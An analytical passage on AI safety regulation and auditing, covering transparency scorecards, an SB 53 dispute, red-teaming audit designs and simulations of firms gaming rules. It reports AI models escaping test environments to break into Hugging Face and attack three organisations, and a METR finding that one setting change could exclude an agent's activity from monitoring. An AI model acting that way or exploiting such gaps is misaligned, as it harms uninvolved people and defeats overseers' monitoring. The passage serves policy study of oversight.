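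The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to copy. They averaged 17 percent, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. A company that scored zero may still protect its models, because points were given only for what companies disclosed. A careful company might also prefer to say little about security. Secrecy about red-teaming is harder to justify, since a developer can reveal how long a team worked and what access it had without publishing the attacks.

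*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by Wan, Klyman and colleagues, measures disclosure more broadly. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. Changes to the questions and the list of companies may explain part of the fall, but it still counts against the idea that developers will steadily disclose more without a law. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. These scores don't measure how hard each company works on safety, and IBM's models are less powerful than those of some companies with much lower scores.

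The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, tries to judge companies' safety work as well as their disclosure in its *AI Safety Index*. For the December 2025 edition, a panel of experts graded eight companies using public evidence and a company survey. Anthropic and OpenAI got the highest grade, a C+. The grades depend on the panel's view of what a safe developer should do. An expert who thinks no one can yet control very powerful AI will give low grades even to a company that works hard on safety.

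These scorecards can show whether a document exists, when it appeared and what it covers. They can put some pressure on developers, as the public pollution register may have done for American factories, but that register measured pollution itself, which the public cared about. A developer that earns a higher score by publishing a longer report may not have made its model any safer.

### A dispute over what a framework promised

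The first prominent accusation under SB 53 came within weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026, Fortune reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI was treating the model as highly capable in cybersecurity. The Midas Project argued that the company's own framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting deceptively or sabotaging work, and that OpenAI had released it without them.

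OpenAI replied that its framework was ambiguously worded. It said it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that had both strong cyber abilities and the ability to work independently for long periods, and that it didn't believe the model had the second ability. The company said it was confident it had complied with SB 53.

The case shows one benefit of making developers publish their promises and keep them. A small outside group could identify a possible breach by comparing the framework with the release, without access to OpenAI's systems. But the argument was over the meaning of a sentence, so even a ruling against OpenAI wouldn't establish whether its staff had tested the model carefully. The fine for one violation could be at most $1 million, and the easiest way for any developer to avoid a similar accusation would be to reword its framework.

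### When the test itself causes harm

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during the company's own safety tests, and Anthropic disclosed that Claude had reached the internet during its tests and attacked three organisations. The European Commission may open formal investigations of both companies in December 2026 or January 2027, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by the Greek news site Newsit in *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*. The Commission replied that it had only sent requests for information, in October, and was assessing the answers.

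The companies had tested their models for dangerous cyber abilities, which is the kind of activity that safety laws require, and an official with a checklist would have recorded the tests as done. But Anthropic's tests were set up so that a model could reach real organisations. A company can therefore run a required test carelessly, and this can harm people who had nothing to do with it.

These failures don't prove that either company was trying to save money or effort. They may even have happened because the tests were ambitious, since a two-week run through familiar attacks would probably never have given a model the tools and freedom to break into anything. To separate neglect from an honest mistake, an auditor would have to find out who checked that the test environment was sealed, whether anyone had warned that it wasn't, and how quickly staff noticed the attack.

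SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act fine developers for failing to report certain incidents, which partly offsets the temptation to hide them. From 2027, California will publish anonymous, combined summaries of the incidents reported to it. This protects companies that report, but it also prevents outsiders from using the summaries to compare developers.

The EU has not yet settled whether its rules apply to these incidents. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* cites legal experts who think the AI Act covers only models already on the market. A Commission official read the Act more broadly, saying that it doesn't apply during testing but does if a model escapes the test and affects the EU market. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents might count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If the Commission takes that view and the courts accept it,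 a developer could face a fine of up to 3 percent of its turnover for careless testing, even if it had completed every required test.

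## Can required activities and audits be combined?

Requiring developers to log their safety activities gives auditors something to test. Without that requirement, a developer that ran a superficial exercise can tell the auditor that it kept no notes. The prospect of an audit also gives developers a reason to keep the logs honest, since they could otherwise write whatever they like. Requiring the activities still helps when the regulator has too few auditors, because developers that would have done no red-teaming have to do a little.

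### A combined design in the running example

Suppose a law requires every developer to red-team each new model, log every attack and store a copy of the tested model that nobody can alter. After the developers file their reports, the regulator randomly selects a quarter of the exercises. For each one, outside experts attack the stored copy until they find three serious flaws, using only techniques that red-teamers knew at the time of the original exercise. They then check whether the developer's team had found the same flaws.

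As in the earlier example of a fresh test, the team misses at least two of the three flaws in 78 percent of thin exercises and 10 percent of earnest ones. The regulator could fine all of these developers. But auditors may be able to tell from the log whether the team attacked the part of the model with a missed flaw and failed to find it, or never tried. Suppose, with invented figures, that auditors find the log adequate for 80 percent of earnest exercises and 10 percent of thin ones, regardless of which flaws the team missed.

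| When the regulator fines an audited developer | Thin exercises fined | Earnest exercises fined | Fine needed (millions) | Earnest developer's expected fine (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The log is inadequate | 90% | 20% | $51 | $2.6 |
| The team missed two or more flaws | 78% | 10% | $53 | $1.4 |
| Both | 71% | 2% | $53 | $0.3 |

Combining the two tests barely changes the fine needed to make earnest work worthwhile, but it spares careful developers most of the undeserved fines. A careful team is fined only if it is unlucky in its search and also keeps poor notes.

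The law also has to deter developers from hiding flaws they find. A developer that had found all three flaws could delete one from its log without risking a fine, because the rule tolerates one miss. Suppose fixing the flaw costs 5 million dollars, outsiders repeat one exercise in four, and they have an 80 percent chance of finding the flaw when they do. A developer that hides the flaw then has a 20 percent chance of having to fix it anyway and pay a separate fine for hiding it. For hiding a flaw to cost more than fixing it on average, that fine has to be more than 20 million dollars, and higher still if the regulator can't always prove that the developer knew.

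### Where the design can fail

The outsiders may not find three serious flaws. If they found three in only half the models they attacked, and the regulator could not fine developers in the other cases, the fine would have to double to about 105 million dollars. A developer with an unusually safe model would then risk little by testing it lightly. That would be harmless if the developer knew the model was safe, but developers usually need the testing to find out.

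The outsiders can also do superficial work, so the regulator would still need the rechecks and central payment that made auditors more honest in Gujarat. Even a well-run repeat covers only red-teaming, so a developer could still neglect other safety work, such as monitoring after release.

### A simulation of firms that learn the rules

Two simulations from 2026 test parts of such a combination. Neither uses data on real firms.

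*When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (Xufeng He, 2026) simulates markets of 80 firms that choose among seven strategies, from doing more than the law requires to openly breaking it. Firms learn which strategies pay and copy profitable competitors. The law limits how risky their conduct may be, and the simulation counts the firms that settle just inside that limit. The table shows averages from 30 runs of each regime, with harm measured on an index that has no real-world unit.

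| Regime | Firms just inside the limit | Firms over the limit | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague fixed rule | 36.7% | 22.3% | 0.175 |
| Precise fixed rule | 41.1% | 27.1% | 0.202 |
| Precise rule, updated after harm or crowding near the limit | 40.9% | 22.4% | 0.194 |
| Precise rule, adjusted by a learning algorithm | 38.2% | 18.5% | 0.183 |
| Precise, updated rule with random audit margins and outcome checks | 38.0% | 21.1% | 0.177 |

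Harm increased when the rule was made precise enough for a computer to apply, because firms could more easily find the limit and stay close to it. Updating the rule helped a little. The learning algorithm helped more, but it kept changing the rules, by about 15 times as much as the design in the last row.

That last design adds two defences without increasing the expected number of audits. Random audit margins make it harder for a firm to know how close it can get to the limit before it attracts attention. An outcome check lets the regulator step in when a late and imprecise measure of actual harm is high, even if the firm is within the limit. Together they cut harm from 0.202 to 0.177, which is still no better than the vague rule. About 80 percent of firms continued to use strategies near or over the limit.

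He then removed one defence at a time in a smaller set of 12 runs. Harm rose from 0.177 to 0.197 without the outcome check, but only to 0.179 without the random margins. With neither defence in place and the chance of an audit raised from 12 to 16 percent, harm was 0.196.

The outcome check therefore accounted for most of the effect. Random audits may still matter, because firms in every version faced some chance of an audit, and the random margins only added more uncertainty. The outcome check also depended on the regulator being able to observe harm. With a rare catastrophe, the regulator would see no harm until it was too late, so a fresh attack on the model is probably the closest substitute for the check.

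The size of these effects depends on the costs and harms that the author assigned to each strategy. When he widened the band that counts as "just inside the limit", the combined design no longer reduced crowding there. The simulation still gives a reason to worry about a red-teaming law so exact that developers can calculate the minimum it requires.

### Known and private audit schedules

*A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) simulates a company that reports a score to an auditor twelve times. The auditor checks some of the reports, and each check reveals the true score.

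One simulated company inflated its score by five percentage points only in rounds when it expected no audit. When the company knew the audit dates, the auditor never caught it in 30 runs. Choosing four dates at random made no difference if the company saw which dates were chosen. Adding audits after a suspicious report didn't help either, because the company was honest on the known dates and never raised suspicion.

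The researchers then kept the four dates private and tested two other companies, one that exaggerated every time and one that guessed the dates. The auditor caught both in every run, on average in about the second or third round. This result mostly follows from the odds, since a company has only a 1 in 495 chance of guessing all four dates.

The simulation includes no profits or fines, so it tests whether the auditor catches exaggeration, not whether the threat of being caught prevents it. The company that always exaggerated kept doing so just as much after the auditor caught it. The Chilean fish markets provide better evidence that unpredictable visits change behaviour.

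A second result, from Burnat and Davidson, is more relevant to combining required activities with audits. They show that a company could get away with a false score by basing it on less evidence, even if the auditor checked every report, because the auditor allows for sampling error. With a sample of 1,000 cases, a score near 50 percent has a margin of error of about 3 points, so a 5-point exaggeration is detectable. With 100 cases, the margin is almost 10 points, and the same exaggeration falls within it.

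The first audit exposed the small samples because a rule required at least 500 cases. Without that rule, more audits couldn't have exposed them. A red-teaming law could require a minimum number of varied attacks on each subject, so that a developer can't claim a low failure rate from a handful of tries. Some honest companies would also miss the minimum because they had few cases to report, so regulators should probably ask about a small sample before imposing a fine.

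### Reviews of a company's own safety framework

Several current proposals contain parts of the combined design. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) proposes that an outside reviewer check whether a developer follows its own safety framework. By May 2025, 12 companies had published such frameworks, and Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had promised to commission reviews.

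The reviewer would judge whether the developer followed its framework, not whether the framework was good enough. A developer that promised little could therefore pass with little work, as it could under California's law. The review could still reveal broken promises. Homewood and colleagues cite research in which employees performed better when they expected an audit, and note that staff sometimes tell reviewers about problems they haven't raised with managers. But staff may also censor themselves, and a mistaken review could give the public false confidence.

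How much the review detects depends on what the reviewer sees. In the least demanding version, an accounting firm looks at sources such as public documents and organisation charts, and the company only has to acknowledge that the review took place. A superficial red-team exercise would almost certainly pass this version. In the most demanding version, the reviewer also examines technical systems, and the company publishes a summary.

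Even that version has no fine and happens every 12 months. The paper covers reviews on a fixed schedule, after particular events or whenever the company wants one, but not at random. The most demanding version does delay certain actions, possibly including a release, until the company complies in key areas. For a developer with large sales, a delay of a few weeks could cost more than the fines in the running example. But the reviews are voluntary, so a developer that expected a costly delay could decline to be reviewed.

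### Assessors inside the company

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends giving independent evaluators employee-level access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, usually in the developer's offices. The evaluators would first assess how the developer monitors and restricts the AI agents it uses internally and whether its models behave as intended.

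Two early trials suggest both the value and the limits of this access. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents. The employee found, among other problems, that changing one setting could mislabel an agent's activity and so exclude it from monitoring entirely. METR thought an outsider without specific knowledge of Anthropic's systems would have found this very hard to notice.

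The second trial followed the break-in at Hugging Face. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had behaved. They couldn't query the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove almost any non-public information from their report.

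In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to host an outside team with ongoing access, including desks and company laptops. OpenAI's Sam Altman then promised independent evaluators employee-like access. Charnock and colleagues want such teams to publish detailed reports at least every three months. They also want developers to have no right to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable.

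These pledges could raise the detection rate considerably, since an evaluator who can question the red team and read its messages is much harder to mislead than one who receives a finished report. They add much less to the penalty. A bad finding would go to a senior employee, then to the board if the problem remained serious, and in extreme cases to a government body. Beyond that, the developer would mainly risk embarrassment, which may matter a lot to a company like Alder, which markets itself as careful, but very little to one like Cedar.

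Publication therefore matters for deterrence as well as openness. The paper discusses a clause letting a developer withdraw before the findings came out, which might persuade more companies to take part. But a developer would probably use it when the findings were worst, and so escape most of the penalty. A chief executive's promise is also easier to withdraw than a legal duty, especially after a damaging report.

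### Does a permanent presence still need surprise?

Charnock and colleagues prefer continuous assessment to unannounced visits. Visitors may need security checks, special computers and supervision, which are hard to arrange without warning. A permanent team already has these arrangements in place, and it leaves no gap between visits in which a developer can relax. The American nuclear regulator keeps at least two resident inspectors at each plant for similar reasons.

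But a small resident team can't watch everything a large developer does. Suppose a company runs 40 safety tests a year and the team has time to examine ten closely. If the company knows in advance which ten, it can neglect the other 30. If the team instead picks tests at random after the work is done, every test has a 25 percent chance of being examined closely.

Permanent access removes the surprise of a visit, but it makes unannounced checks easier. An evaluator who already has a laptop and permission to read the logs can pick one to inspect the same day. She can also ask to see a test while it is running, which an outsider could rarely arrange in time.

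After long contact with evaluators, staff may learn which questions they ask, or move awkward conversations to channels they can't read. Evaluators may come to like the staff or hope for a job with them. The paper suggests rotating evaluators, making them wait before they can join a developer, and having colleagues who don't work at the company review their findings. Occasional random checks by a separate team would add protection, because that team would have no relationship with the staff to preserve.

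### Lower fines for faults that developers report

A developer may discover after release that its red team missed a serious flaw. If reporting it brings the full fine, the developer has a reason to keep quiet. A law could set lower fines for flaws that developers find and report themselves.

Suppose the fine for hiding a flaw is 50 million dollars, fixing it costs 5 million, and a developer that stays silent still has a 20 percent chance of being caught. Silence then costs the developer 11 million on average, because if caught it pays for both the fine and the fix. Reporting costs 5 million plus whatever reduced fine the law sets, so the developer will report if that fine is below 6 million.

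Without audits, a developer would face no penalty for staying silent, so even a complete waiver would get few reports from one that cares only about money. The discount therefore depends on the audits.

The discount could also weaken the incentive to test properly. If reporting a flaw cancelled every penalty, a developer could save 9 million dollars on red-teaming, let its customers find the flaws, and then report them. The waiver should cover the failure to disclose a flaw but leave the original exercise open to audit. It should also end as soon as the developer learns that the regulator has selected the exercise for audit, because otherwise developers would wait to report flaws until they were selected.

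### Cheaper evidence and cheaper paperwork

AI systems can increasingly do the work that these laws require. In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) call this automated compliance. They expect AI to make it cheaper to attack models, run safety tests, watch for incidents and write reports for regulators. Some duties would remain expensive, such as guarding a data centre or attacking a model by hand, and no tool can shorten a legally required waiting period.

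When testing is cheaper, a developer saves less by doing it badly. If AI cut the cost of an earnest exercise from 10 million dollars to 3 million, and the cost of a thin one from 1 million to 100,000, the saving would fall from 9 million to 2.9 million. The fine needed in the combined design would then fall from 53 million to about 17 million, which more developers could afford.

O'Keefe and Frazier suggest that some laws should take effect only once an adequate tool exists. In their example, a tool for deciding which models a law covers would have to make each kind of error no more than 1 percent of the time and cost no more than $10,000 per model. They acknowledge that a dangerous ability might emerge before the tool exists.

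They also suggest that companies that properly use an approved compliance tool could face fewer inspections, or that courts could presume these companies had obeyed the law unless someone proved otherwise. Companies that gave the tool false or incomplete information would lose this protection, but fewer inspections would make it less likely that anyone found out. If auditors checked one in ten of these companies' exercises instead of one in four, the fine would have to be two and a half times as large to have the same effect.

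It seems reasonable to infer that automation also makes empty paperwork cheaper, though the paper doesn't argue this. A system that can summarise a real exercise can probably also write a convincing log of a poor one. Suppose such logs looked adequate for 80 percent of thin exercises, the same share as for earnest ones. If earnest work still cost 9 million dollars more, the combined design would need a fine of about 265 million, because most developers that had missed flaws would now escape the fine by showing an adequate-looking log. The regulator would do better to ignore the log and fine developers for the missed flaws alone, which would bring the fine needed back to 53 million.

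Automation could also help the regulator repeat more exercises. If AI cut the cost of each repeat from $2 million to $200,000, repeating all 20 exercises in a year would cost $4 million, less than half the $10 million cost of repeating five at the old price. But if the regulator and the developer used the same tool, they would probably find and miss the same flaws.
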